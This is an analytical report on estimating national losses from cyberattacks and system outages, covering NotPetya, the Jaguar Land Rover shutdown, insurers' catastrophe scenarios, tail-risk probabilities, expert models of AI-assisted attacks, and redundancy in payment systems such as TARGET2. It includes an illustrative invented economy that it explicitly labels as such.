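The rigid results can't be realistic for every country. They imply that the failure of even an average Australian firm would reduce national output by 20%, yet firms close there all the time without losses on that scale. The flexible results are more believable for ordinary failures, but they assume essential links are assigned at random, so they are of little use for estimating the effects of losing a system that everyone needs.

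The results also depend heavily on the 5% threshold. In the American network, 6.7% of links meet it, while about 28% are at or above 1% of the buyer's spending. Lowering the threshold to 1% would therefore make roughly four times as many suppliers essential. Losses would probably rise sharply, since any of these suppliers could then stop a buyer's production.

No spending threshold would solve the problem, though. A firm may spend 6% of its budget on cardboard that ten suppliers could provide, and 0.1% on customs clearance that only one platform could provide. With a 5% threshold, the model would treat the cardboard supplier as essential and the customs platform as replaceable. A threshold low enough to include the platform would also include easily replaced suppliers, such as the firm's window cleaner.

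Omitting small supply links can also distort estimates of risk. When Bhattathiripad and Veetil deleted all American links below 1% of a buyer's spending, losses from the worst 0.1% of failures rose 1.8 times in the flexible version of the model. They conclude that incomplete data overstate risk, because small suppliers give buyers alternatives. This is reasonable for a second supplier of cardboard, but a payment service may have no alternative even if it accounts for little of a buyer's spending, and deleting that link would hide the risk.

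### NotPetya and the customers of its victims

Researchers can use a real attack to measure how far losses spread without having to decide which inputs are essential. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malicious software meant to cripple Ukrainian organisations. It was a common-cause failure because it entered through accounting software that firms in Ukraine used for tax reporting, and reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

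Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, identified eight listed companies that the attack hit directly, along with 233 of their customers and 320 of their suppliers. They compared these customers and suppliers, before and after the attack, with firms of similar size in the same country and industry without such a connection. For example, they could compare a medical equipment maker that shipped with Maersk to one that used another shipping line. Before the attack, the profits of customers and comparison firms had followed similar trends.

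| Group | Change in yearly profit as a share of assets |
|---|---|
| All customers of the victims | −1.3 percentage points |
| Customers with 1–4 suppliers in the victim's industry | −2.9 points |
| Customers with 5 or more | no significant change |
| Suppliers of the victims | no significant change |

The median firm's annual profit was about 5% of its assets, so 1.3 points is about a quarter of a typical year's profit. The margin of error is wide, at about 1.2 points either way. But losses varied as one would expect. They were smaller for customers with more alternative suppliers and larger when the victim made specialised products.

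The losses fell mainly on customers, whereas the inoperability model traces them to suppliers. Suppliers could perhaps deliver later or sell to someone else, while a customer without a part had to wait. The study found no effect on the customers' own customers.

The best-known result from Crosignani and colleagues is that the eight victims lost $1.8 billion and their customers $7.3 billion, about four times as much. This ratio is less reliable than the finding that customers lost money. They say they calculated the customers' loss by combining the estimated 1.3-point fall in profitability with the number, average assets and profitability of customers in four size groups. Those averages give $7.3 billion if each customer's profit falls by 1.3%. But the estimate is for a fall equal to 1.3% of assets, which for the same customers would be about $118 billion a year, or 65 times the victims' loss.

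The $118 billion estimate is also hard to believe. It appears to weight small and large customers equally, although the largest quarter hold about four-fifths of the assets. If the largest customers lost a smaller share of their assets, the total would be much lower. The study is good evidence about which customers suffered, but its fourfold ratio shouldn't go into the loss formula as a value for m.

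Maersk lost about $300 million, a sixth of the victims' total losses. It took ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Its volume fell by only 20% because staff handled the rest by hand, including at terminals in New York and New Jersey that switched to paper. Maersk's customers could also book with other shipping lines, whereas importers have no alternative to the national customs service.

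Customers coped partly by borrowing. American customers increased the share of their bank credit lines in use by 4.5 to 8.4 percentage points more than similar firms did. They paid slightly higher interest but were no more likely to miss payments, and they did not significantly cut jobs or investment. They also found new suppliers, mostly within six months, and later stopped buying from some of the suppliers that had been attacked. The attack came during an economic expansion, when banks were willing to lend. In a payment outage, an agreed credit line may be of little use if the bank can't send the money.

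### From customers' profits to GDP

These profit losses can't simply be added to a country's GDP loss. The customers were in many countries, and the study left out unlisted firms, which may have less access to credit. It also excluded directly hit firms in Ukraine, where the attack did the most damage.

The comparison with similar firms can also exaggerate the loss to a country, because some of those firms are competitors. Suppose a refrigerator maker that depends on a victim loses $10 million, and a rival in the same country gains $4 million by selling to its customers. Comparing the two firms would give a loss of $14 million, but the country has lost only $6 million.

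Value added consists mainly of wages and profits, so if a firm keeps all its staff at the same pay, its lost profit roughly equals its lost value added. Paying for air freight also reduces a firm's profit, but the economy loses less than the firm does because much of the payment becomes income for the airline. Unlike daily sales, yearly profits already account for output that firms made up later in the year.

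### The £1.9 billion estimate for Jaguar Land Rover

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, normally built about 1,000 cars a day in Britain. It stopped production for five weeks from 1 September 2025 after a cyberattack, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan during the crisis. Criminals claimed responsibility for the attack, but investigators later saw Russian involvement, according to The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026).

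In October, the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a non-profit body that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the JLR attack cost Britain £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The attack affected more than 5,000 organisations. Nearly all the cost came from lost manufacturing output at JLR and its suppliers, and the rest included losses at dealerships. The insurance industry funds the centre, according to Sharecast News (2025).

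JLR bore over half the cost of the cyber attack, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* (2025). That leaves less than £950 million for everyone else, or under £190,000 each on average. A few suppliers probably had very large losses, while thousands had small ones.

The estimate depended on the centre's forecast that full production might not return until January 2026, which it based on how long JLR took to restart after the first Covid lockdown (Computer Weekly, *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*). JLR (2026) reported that production was back to normal by mid-November. The same method should give a lower figure with the actual date.

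As a separate check, the table converts the fall in motor manufacturing reported by Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) into pounds, assuming GDP of about £3 trillion a year.

| Period | Fall in motor manufacturing | Effect on GDP | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, compared with August | 28.6% | −0.17 points | £0.4bn |
| September–November, compared with June–August | 18.9% | −0.11 points | £0.8bn |

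The second row is more useful because it covers both the shutdown and the restart. It includes carmakers and many parts makers but leaves out dealers and suppliers in other industries, such as steel and haulage. It also includes falls unrelated to the attack. The ONS quotes the industry's trade body as saying that plant restructuring had reduced commercial vehicle output.

JLR's estimated loss is over half of the £1.9 billion, or more than £950 million, which is larger than the £0.8 billion fall for the whole motor industry. If both figures measure value added, they are difficult to reconcile. The centre assumed a slower recovery, which explains part of the gap. The gap probably also arises because a company's financial loss can include repair bills, which are often income for other British firms. The true loss of GDP could still exceed £0.8 billion once suppliers in other industries are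 included, but the official figures provide little evidence that the full £1.9 billion was lost GDP.

JLR's accounts are even harder to use. In July to September it lost £485 million before tax and exceptional items, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier. JLR (2025) blamed the loss partly on American tariffs and the planned end of older Jaguar models. From October to December, its sales to dealers were 43% lower than a year earlier, partly because new cars take time to reach dealers around the world, according to JLR (2026). Some of those lost sales were of cars that JLR did not build in September, so adding lost sales to lost production would count those cars twice.

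The attack would have been barely visible in total GDP. The ONS first reported that GDP fell by 0.1% in the three months to October, then revised this to no change. That revision was about as large as the motor industry's entire effect on GDP in the three months to November. An analyst estimating the cost of an outage this size needs data for the industry or, better, for individual firms.

If JLR bore over half the total loss, losses elsewhere were smaller than its own, so m was below 2. That is close to the 1.44 to 1.76 that Dynes and colleagues found for manufacturers and a refiner. But JLR sells finished cars, and a driver whose new car is late can usually keep using the old one. A customs platform's users include factories waiting for parts, so m could be considerably higher if a customs outage lasts long enough for their stocks to run out.

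## Estimating the probability of very large losses

The Jaguar Land Rover shutdown barely showed in Britain's GDP. Governments and insurers also worry about tail risk, the probability and size of losses far larger than the usual ones. The average loss is a poor measure of this risk, because a country that loses $60 million a year on average might lose about that much every year, or nothing in most years and several billion dollars once in a lifetime.

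### From a rate to a probability

An exceedance probability is the chance that at least one outage in a given year costs more than some amount x. It depends on the expected number of damaging outages per year, λ (lambda), and on S(x), the share of outages that cost more than x. If outages happen independently of one another:

exceedance probability = 1 − e^(−λ × S(x))

For rare losses, this is almost the same as λ × S(x).

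Analysts often use a Pareto distribution for large losses:

S(x) = (minimum loss / x)^α

The exponent α sets how quickly outages become rarer as losses grow, and a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is 1.2, outages costing at least $1 billion are 2.3 times as common as those costing at least $2 billion.

Suppose the invented economy has one damaging outage every five years, with a minimum loss of $50 million and an exponent of 1.2. The share of outages that cost more than $1 billion, or 1% of GDP, is (50/1,000)^1.2, about 2.7%. Multiplying by 0.2 outages a year gives a yearly probability of about 0.55%, or about once in 180 years. The chance of at least one such outage over fifty years is about 24%.

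These settings are illustrative and do not come from data. Half of the outages cost less than $89 million, but the average is $300 million because a few cost far more.

### Why past averages say little

Fifty years of records would contain about ten outages, and there is a 76% chance that none cost more than $1 billion. In that case, the average recorded loss would typically be around $139 million, less than half the true average, because outages above $1 billion make up 2.7% of the total but account for 55% of the expected loss. If the eleventh outage cost $3 billion, the recorded average would rise to about $400 million.

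Ten outages are also too few to estimate the exponent well. The estimate would be wrong by more than 0.4 about a third of the time. The yearly probability of a $1 billion loss would be 0.17% with an exponent of 1.6 and 1.8%, eleven times as high, with an exponent of 0.8.

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, show how heavy tails can arise. In 2017, the WannaCry worm infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, doubling its reach every 1.2 hours, before a researcher activated a switch in its code that stopped most of the damage. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) calculates that if the worm had kept doubling and no computer had been protected, the damage would have grown from $2 billion to $66 billion after six more hours and $3.9 trillion after thirteen.

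They consider this simple model's results too high and put the worst case at around $100 billion. But the model shows how a small difference in timing can produce an enormous difference in cost.

The cost of a national outage can grow faster than its length. In the port example, the total delay grew with the square of the closure's length. If closure lengths follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2.4, and costs grow with the square of length, the exponent for costs is only 1.2.

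### What AI could change

In the invented economy, AI could make outages more frequent by making attacks cheaper to attempt. It could also make each outage more expensive by helping attackers damage backups or strike on a busy payday. If it enabled simultaneous attacks, or common-cause failures through a shared flaw, very large losses could become more common relative to small ones, which would lower the exponent.

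| Case | Yearly chance of a loss above $1bn | Above $10bn |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 0.55% | 0.035% |
| Three times as many outages | 1.6% | 0.10% |
| Every loss twice as large | 1.3% | 0.08% |
| Exponent of 1.0 instead of 1.2 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| All three changes | 5.8% | 0.6% |

Of the three changes, the heavier tail has the smallest effect on the probability of losses above $1 billion, but at $10 billion it matters about as much as tripling the number of outages, and at larger amounts it matters more. Together, the three changes make a $1 billion loss about eleven times as likely. Lowering the tail exponent from 1.6 to 0.8 raises the probability by at least as much, so ordinary uncertainty about the tail could hide the whole effect of AI.

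A Pareto distribution puts no upper limit on losses, even though losses in a real economy are limited. With the original settings, outages that cost more than a year's GDP account for 22% of the average loss, which makes no sense for a customs platform. With an exponent of 1.0, the average loss is infinite.

Suppose instead that no outage can cost more than $10 billion, which is five weeks of the economy's total output. The average loss then falls from $300 million to $213 million with an exponent of 1.2, and from infinity to $315 million with an exponent of 1.0. The probability of losing more than $1 billion doesn't change, because the limit is above that amount. Exceedance probabilities are therefore often more useful than averages when the limit is unknown.

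A customs outage would have to last 76 days to cost $1 billion if, like the long outage in the earlier example, it stopped 3% of activity and each dollar of direct loss led to 60 cents of indirect loss. That duration is realistic, since Costa Rica's customs system was down for 67 days, but firms would probably find ways to reduce the daily cost over such a long time.

### A $3.5 trillion attack on payments

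With so few large losses on record, insurers often build scenarios instead. Three of the best-known come from Lloyd's (the London insurance market) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies.

The largest scenario describes an attack on a major financial services payment system that disrupts business around the world. Lloyd's (2023) estimated the global loss at $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States and $470 billion in China. The global figure is a weighted average of three versions of the scenario, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

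The $3.5 trillion is the modeled loss in world GDP over those five years. The world produces roughly $290 billion a day, so the loss equals about 12 days of global output. No payment outage would directly stop all economic activity for that long, since many people could still work, use cash or pay later. The total must therefore depend mainly on how much the attack slows growth after payments resume. Lloyd's announcement gives the five-year period but not the length of the outage, so readers can't separate losses during the outage from those that follow.

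It is also unclear whether the Lloyd's probabilities cover one year or five. Lloyd's gives the three versions chances of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12% over the next five years, but labels them as 1-in-30-year, 1-in-200-year and 1-in-1,000-year events, which fits yearly probabilities. A 3.32% chance over five years would be about a 1-in-150-year event. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* also reported the 3.3% as a 1-in-30-year probability.

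The period the probabilities cover matters because Lloyd's multiplies them by the losses to get an expected loss of $140 billion. That is $28 billion a year if the probabilities cover five years, but $140 billion a year if they are yearly, which would be like expecting fourteen attacks as costly as NotPetya every year.

### A $110 billion attack on Asian ports

In the second scenario, ships carry a virus that scrambles cargo records at ports in Asia. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Shen attack cyber risk scenario* estimates losses of $40.8 billion to $109.8 billion, with up to 15 ports closed. The ports are in Singapore, South Korea, China, Japan and Malaysia, according to Lindsey's *Cost of Cyber Attack on Asia-Pacific Ports Could Reach $110 Billion*.

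Lindsey's figures also explain why the regional losses in CSIS's account add up to only $28 billion, far less than the total. They are only the indirect losses, about $27 billion in Asia, $623 million in Europe and $266 million in North America. The remaining $82 billion is direct loss, which implies an m of 1.34, slightly below the values that Dynes and colleagues found for American firms. The total is therefore large mainly because of the direct loss, not because losses spread between industries.

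The direct loss is about $5.5 billion per port. CBO's estimates for a one-week closure of Los Angeles and Long Beach are equivalent to $33 million to $75 million per port per day. If a day's closure cost three times as much at an average Asian port, $5.5 billion would equal 24 to 56 days of closure at every port. A shorter closure could cost that much only if a lot of cargo were lost rather than delayed, an assumption that critics of the 2002 lockout estimates disputed.

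The assumption about how many ports the attack closes probably matters most. If one port closes, ships can go to its neighbours, but this attack closes many of the neighbours too. For that to happen, the same virus would have to work on many different operators' systems before any of them warned the others.

Comparisons with natural disasters can mislead when they confuse insured losses with total economic losses. Natural catastrophes in 2018 caused a total economic loss of $225 billion, according to *Lloyd's Report Looks at "Plausible Scenario" Single Cyber Attack* (2019). Lindsey says $110 billion is half of the insured losses from that year, but it is about half of this total.

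### A trillion-dollar blackout

The third scenario comes from Lloyd's report *Business Blackout* (2015). Attackers destroy or damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, causing a blackout across 15 states and Washington, D.C., that leaves 93 million people without power. The estimated loss is $243 billion in the mildest version and more than $1 trillion in the most extreme.

In the mildest version, half of the power returns within three days and the rest within two weeks, which is equivalent to the whole region losing power for 3.78 days. The most extreme version is equivalent to 13.83 days, so most of the difference in cost comes from duration.

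To estimate the direct loss, Lloyd's multiplied the missing electricity by what a kilowatt-hour is worth to each industry. The values come from a survey of 267 business locations in Austria and range from $0.66 for water and waste firms to $40.75 for construction. The total for all industries and households is about $61 billion in the mildest version.

The blackout stops activity responsible for 32% of American output, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid reveals potentially catastrophic impact* (2015). At 2015 GDP, 3.78 days of that output was worth about $60 billion. The direct loss is therefore roughly what the country would lose if all that production stopped and firms made up none of it later, which is already a severe assumption.

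Yet the headline loss estimate is four times as high. Lost electricity sales add only $1.15 billion, so most of the other $180 billion must come from effects elsewhere in the economy or after power is restored. An m of 4 is possible if the blackout causes lasting harm, but far above the 1.44 to 1.76 in the firm interviews.

The 2003 blackout in the Northeast gives a much lower figure. Knake's *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid* reports that it affected 50 million people for four days and cost between $4 billion and $10 billion. Scaling that cost to 93 million people and 3.78 days gives $7 billion to $18 billion. This is probably too low, because many people in 2003 got their power back sooner and nobody had to replace 50 generators. But even twice that amount would be less than a sixth of the headline figure.

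Lloyd's considers the scenario improbable but within the 1-in-200-year benchmark that insurers must be able to withstand. This estimate is a judgment rather than a measured frequency because, according to the report, there had been no catastrophic cyberattack to learn from.

### One model for six scenarios

The Lloyd's totals are hard to compare because the scenarios differ in many ways. In *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, Eling describes an actuarial study that he and two colleagues first published in 2023. The study modeled six attacks on the United States, all with the dynamic inoperability model.

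| Scenario | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider fails | $0.54bn–1.26bn |
| Internet backbone impaired for about a week | $1.5bn |
| City government services disabled | $23.3bn |
| Extortion through industrial control systems | $11.6bn–34.8bn |
| IT failure across several critical sectors | $24.2bn–47.1bn |
| Hospitals lose records and scheduling | $6.2bn–62.1bn |

The hospital estimate varies tenfold, depending on how much hospitals can still do and how quickly they recover. At the top of that range, the estimated loss from an attack on this one sector is larger than that from a coordinated attack on several. Assumptions about recovery can therefore affect the estimated loss more than the number of targets does.

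Eling concludes that insurers could cover such losses, since even $62 billion is only 0.3% of US GDP and about half the cost of Hurricane Katrina. That is reassuring about these six scenarios but doesn't set an upper limit on losses. The inoperability model leaves out much of the production that stops for lack of inputs, and the low estimate for a cloud failure is based on a quick recovery.

The table compares the scenarios with some of the costliest events on record.

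| Event or scenario | Estimated cost | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | $5.4bn | It happened |
| Northeast blackout, 2003 | $4bn–10bn | It happened |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10bn | It happened |
| Eling's hospital scenario | Up to $62bn | – |
| Asian ports | $41bn–110bn | – |
| US grid | $243bn to over $1tn | Within 1 in 200 years |
| Global payments | $2.2tn–16tn | 1 in 30 to 1 in 1,000 years |

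These figures mix lost revenue, lost GDP and repair costs, but that doesn't explain gaps as large as the one between NotPetya and the mildest payments scenario, which costs about 220 times as much.

### SaferAI's models of AI misuse

None of these scenarios isolates how much AI adds. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, tried to estimate this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one:

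expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker has to complete every step in a chain to succeed. If there are ten steps and AI raises the chance of completing each one from 80% to 90%, the chance of completing all ten rises from 11% to 35%. Small increases in the other factors also multiply together. If AI raised all four factors by 50%, the expected loss would be about five times as high.

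SaferAI estimated the effect of AI as follows:

1. Use past incidents to estimate each factor in a world where attackers get no real help from AI, and have a security expert check the values.
2. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The problems come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws.
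3. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times and multiply them to get a distribution of expected losses.

The experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. Nine of the 43 people SaferAI approached took part, and they covered only one kind of attack, ransomware against small firms. Their estimates took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight kinds of attack, SaferAI asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts.

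With the best AI of late 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine cases. It rose further with a hypothetical AI that could solve every problem in both tests. No single factor explained the increase across all the models. Since frontier models now complete whole simulated attacks, the hypothetical AI is probably a better guide to late 2026 than the best AI of late 2025.

AI appeared to reduce losses in two cases, espionage and ransomware against large firms, partly because the language model often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. When a few very high values account for most of an average, cutting them off lowers the average even if the typical attack is just as damaging.

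SaferAI could compare the language model's estimates with people's only for ransomware attacks on small firms. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. People also predicted a much larger increase in total losses, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The two models of attacks on infrastructure, which are closest to an attack on a single-point system, rely entirely on the language model's estimates, so their results may be too low.

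The human experts grew less certain as the AI became more capable. A few very high estimates pulled the average above the middle half of the results. The experts had evidence about what existing models could do, but had to guess how attackers would use much better ones.

SaferAI's distributions show how uncertain experts are about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year, so they are not exceedance probabilities. If every expert knew the invented economy's true rate and distribution, they would all give an average of $60 million a year and the method would show no uncertainty, even though the economy would still have a 0.55% chance each year of losing more than $1 billion at once.

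SaferAI acknowledges that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and that modelling it separately would be better. It also advises against using its numbers for decisions yet, because nobody has checked them against real incidents.

### Asking for the answer directly

A critic who commented on SaferAI's post doubted that multiplying many narrow estimates was better than asking experts how much damage they expected. He argued that attacks might become more frequent once they were profitable, and that victims would spend more on defence as losses rose. SaferAI's models miss both effects because they treat the factors as independent and keep defences fixed. SaferAI agreed that this was a serious limitation, but replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may each imagine a different scenario when they answer a broad one.

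Halstead and Righetti of GovAI tried both approaches for worms that destroy or encrypt data. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed security experts and superforecasters, people with very good records of predicting events. One question was how likely a worm was to cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Respondents answered it once assuming no further progress in AI, and once assuming that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the most powerful kind of attack software.

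| Median answer | No further AI progress | With the AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | About 12% | 41% |
| Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |

Each wave had only 17 to 21 respondents. The second column assumes that anyone can use the AI without safeguards. The median expert expected this capability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti think both dates now look too late, because the survey came before Claude Mythos Preview.

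The answers also imply a very heavy tail. Without further AI progress, the median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in the year. Fitting a Pareto distribution to this figure and the 12% gives an exponent of about 1.0. For superforecasters, who gave a 0.1% chance, the exponent is about 0.85. These values are rough because one question was about a single attack and the other about a whole year, but both imply a tail at least as heavy as the invented economy's.

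The small chance of very large losses makes the survey's estimates of average damage hard to trust. Two worms caused at least $1 billion of damage each between 2009 and 2025, and the average over that period was roughly $1 billion a year. But respondents' median estimates of expected damage were $10 billion to $15 billion a year even without further AI progress, which Halstead and Righetti find implausible. For the median expert, the 0.095% chance of a very large loss alone adds between $1 billion and $9.5 billion a year, and 17 years of records are too few to check a probability that small.

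### What the record can rule out

No cyberattack has caused close to a trillion dollars of damage. NotPetya, probably the costliest, caused about 1% of that. Attackers have had many years to do worse, so the lack of a larger loss is some evidence that the biggest scenarios underestimate how hard it is to attack many targets at once, or how well people cope afterwards.

The absence of very rare events is weak evidence of how rare they are. As a rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in n years, its rate is probably below 3/n a year. Seventeen years without a trillion-dollar attack therefore rule out little except rates above about 18% a year. The chance of seeing no such attack in that time would be 92% if the true rate were 1 in 200 years and 99% if it were 1 in 2,000 years, so the record is little help in distinguishing the two rates.

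Nearly all of that record also comes from before AI could help attackers much. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the Cybench tasks. If only 2026 reflects what attackers can now do, the same rule of thumb excludes only rates above three a year, which were already implausible.

Smaller losses could reveal some changes sooner. If AI tripled the number of damaging outages in the invented economy, the country would expect six in ten years instead of two, and would probably notice. A heavier tail is much harder to detect. Distinguishing an exponent of 1.0 from one of 1.2 with reasonable confidence would take about 140 outages, or 700 years of records at one outage every five years. Fifty similar countries that pooled their records would still need about 14 years.

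## Which forms of redundancy limit the largest losses

Operators buy most of their redundancy for ordinary failures, such as a broken disk or a power cut. The largest losses come from outages that last for weeks or stop several systems at once, and a backup that works well for a broken disk may be useless in such an outage. The table compares five forms of redundancy.

| Form | What it mainly reduces | Main cost | How it fails |
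|---|---|---|---|
| Identical standby at a second site | Length of outages caused by fire, power cuts or broken equipment | A second set of equipment | The same flaw or false data reaches both sites |
| Simpler backup on different software | Length of outages caused by flaws or false data | A second system to maintain and practise on | It lacks functions, or people decide too late to use it |
| Second provider or route | Share of activity stopped | Capacity that usually sits idle | The providers share a weak point, or the second one fills up |
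| Offline and manual fallbacks | Share of activity stopped | Training and unpaid debts | Capacity is low and staff forget how to use them |
| Stocks and cash held by users | Losses in the first days, including indirect ones | Storage and lost interest | They run out |

### Which improvement reduces the tail most

The invented economy had a 0.55% chance each year of a loss above $1 billion. Suppose its government can afford to do one of three things: halve the number of successful attacks, halve the cost of every outage, or rebuild failed systems fast enough to keep every loss below $1 billion.

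The 0.55% figure came from a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2. The table also shows results for a heavier tail, a lighter tail, and a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve) with the same median and mean as the original.

| Yearly chance of a loss above $1bn | Exponent 1.2 | Exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1.6 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 0.55% | 1.8% | 0.17% | 1.2% |
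| Half as many attacks | 0.27% | 0.91% | 0.08% | 0.60% |
| Every loss halved | 0.24% | 1.0% | 0.055% | 0.46% |
| Fast restoration that fails one time in ten | 0.055% | 0.18% | 0.017% | 0.12% |
| Fast restoration that never fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fast restoration ranks first in every column. The order of the other two forms of redundancy depends on the tail of the loss distribution. Halving every loss multiplies the probability of exceeding a given large loss by 2^−α, which is less than a half only if the tail exponent α is above 1.

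The ranking changes if the government looks at average losses instead. If losses are limited to $10 billion per outage, they average $43 million a year. Halving the number of attacks or the loss from each one saves $21 million a year. Restoration that reduces only the losses above $1 billion saves $10 million, so it ranks last. In practice, faster restoration would also shorten smaller outages and save more than $10 million.

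The chance of a very large loss depends on how often restoration fails in the worst outages, but an operator mostly sees mild ones. Suppose restoration works in 95% of the outages that would have cost less than $1 billion, but in only half of those that would have cost more. The operator would see it succeed about 94% of the time, yet the chance of a loss above $1 billion would still be 0.27%, no lower than with half as many attacks and no restoration.

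How quickly a system must be restored depends on how much activity has stopped. A customs outage that stopped 3% of activity took 76 days to cost $1 billion. If an attack also stopped the port and card payments, bringing the total to 30% of activity, losses would reach $1 billion in just over a week. Preventing the largest losses therefore requires a rebuild that reliably takes days or weeks, and switching to a backup within minutes would help but isn't necessary.

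### An identical standby

TARGET2, which settled euro payments between banks until T2 replaced it in 2023, had more standby capacity than most national systems. It had four sites, two in each of two regions. If one site failed, the other site in the region could take over, and if both failed, the operators could move the system to the other region. According to the ECB, the operators first made each kind of switch in live operation in 2020, nearly 13 years after the launch.

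On 11 August 2020, TARGET2 lost power because people worked almost simultaneously on two supply units that were meant to back each other up. The second site in the region took over as intended, although some of the banks' connections took several more hours to return.

The outage of 23 October was much worse. At about 2:40 p.m., during maintenance in business hours, a software defect in an outside supplier's network device stopped every settlement service. The nearby standby site couldn't take over. According to BTW Media's account of a review by the consulting firm Deloitte, engineers had added a setting that worked on six of eight devices but triggered the defect on the other two, which disrupted the network that both sites in the region relied on.

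The crisis managers also believed that the separate contingency system was down, which left the other region as their remaining option. The ECB later found that the contingency system was available but had been reported unavailable because of a miscommunication. Ordinary payments had fully resumed by 1:20 a.m., more than ten hours after the failure, and the business day closed at 3:30 a.m. on Saturday. Finextra cited a German report that some instant payments were still late on Monday.

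The timing of the outage limited the damage. BTW Media reports that about 85% of the day's value had already settled when TARGET2 stopped. The system rejected more than 900 payments worth about €12 billion, but that figure does not measure losses.

In three major outages of the euro system, the operators spent longer deciding to switch than switching:

| Outage | Time before the switch began | Time the switch took |
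|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2020 | About 2½ hours | About 1 hour |
| 23 October 2020 | Almost 6 hours | About 2 hours |
| 27 February 2025 | Nearly 8 hours | About 1¼ hours |

Faster equipment would therefore have saved little. A rule forcing a decision after, say, an hour would have saved more, at the risk of some unnecessary switches. BTW Media reports that Deloitte found no clear deadline of this kind, and no test of the switch in the period between the routine site changes of 2019 and 2020. The ECB (2021) accepted Deloitte's general conclusions, including that there were weaknesses in how the operators tested switching and recovery.

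Redundant parts have also failed together. On 31 January 2025, both devices that connected T2 to the Swift messaging network came unplugged, and outgoing messages were held up for 39 minutes. The ECB (2025) was considering moving the devices. Four weeks after that incident, a storage component and its built-in backup both failed, causing the February outage. Multiplying the parts' small individual failure probabilities would have made both incidents look very unlikely, because it assumes that the parts fail independently.

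A second site protects against fire because a fire affects only one location, but a software flaw is present in every copy of the software. In the common-cause formula, β is close to 0 for fires and close to 1 for flaws, so a second site removes almost all of the risk from fire but almost none of the risk from flaws. For the same reason, a standby running the same version would probably have helped little in the two short T2 outages that a software update caused in the summer of 2026.

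False data are worse, because the standby is supposed to copy every change. If an intruder marks a thousand uninspected containers as released, the second site will show the same releases seconds later. The copying that prevents the loss of the last few payments in a fire also spreads the damage in an attack. Operators can't fix this by copying faster or adding a third identical site.

### Copies that an intruder can't reach

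An offline backup is a copy with no connection to the network, so an intruder who controls both live sites can't change it. But it is always somewhat out of date, and it may contain changes the intruder made before the copy was made.

Suppose an intruder began altering records on the customs platform 100 days before anyone noticed. Daily backups from the past month would all contain altered records. A copy from four months ago would be clean, but the platform would have cleared about 2,000 containers a day since the changes began, so officers would have to check 200,000 releases against the traders' own documents. At 10,000 a day, this would take 20 days, a serious outage but well short of the 76 days that would cost the economy $1 billion. Without a clean copy, officers might have only the traders' word to check the releases against.

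The offline copy is only useful if staff can rebuild a working platform from it. In a rebuild drill, they start with the copy and empty machines, and time how long it takes until the first real declaration could go through. This gives a measurement of d, the length of the outage, in place of a guess like the one officials made after the Daejeon fire, which badly underestimated it. The drill also has to continue after the servers start, since half of the outage at Nagoya came after the servers were running.

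Some governments keep copies of their data abroad. Estonia stores copies of important state registers in a "data embassy", a data centre in Luxembourg with the legal protections of an embassy. Days before the Russian invasion of February 2022, Ukraine changed its law to let ministries store data abroad, and it moved many systems to foreign cloud services in the weeks that followed. Microsoft, which hosted some of them, reported that an early missile strike hit a government data centre.

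The Ukrainian case is good evidence that storing data far away protects it in a war. It is weaker evidence about cyberattacks, because an attack can spread to a copy in Luxembourg that updates itself over the network, just as it can to a copy across the street. Disconnecting a copy from the network is a separate protection, which a country does not get just by storing the copy abroad.

### A simpler system on different software

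A backup built on different software can keep working when a flaw stops the main system. A well-known example in payments is the Market Infrastructure Resiliency Service (MIRS), which Swift runs for central banks. When MIRS launched in March 2014, Swift (2014) described it as a third line of support for operators whose first and second sites are in trouble.

The Bank of England's *Background information about invoking the Market Infrastructure Resiliency Service (MIRS)* describes a service the Bank can invoke that has different software and hardware from its own settlement system. MIRS can handle the busiest day's payments, but it leaves out some functions, such as one that helps banks settle payments with less money, because they would make it more complex and harder to maintain.

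If the Bank lost one of its two sites, it would switch to the other in less than an hour without using MIRS. It would probably use MIRS if it lost both sites, or if someone had corrupted the data and investigators needed to examine the system before a restart. It would then expect to stay on MIRS for two days or more.

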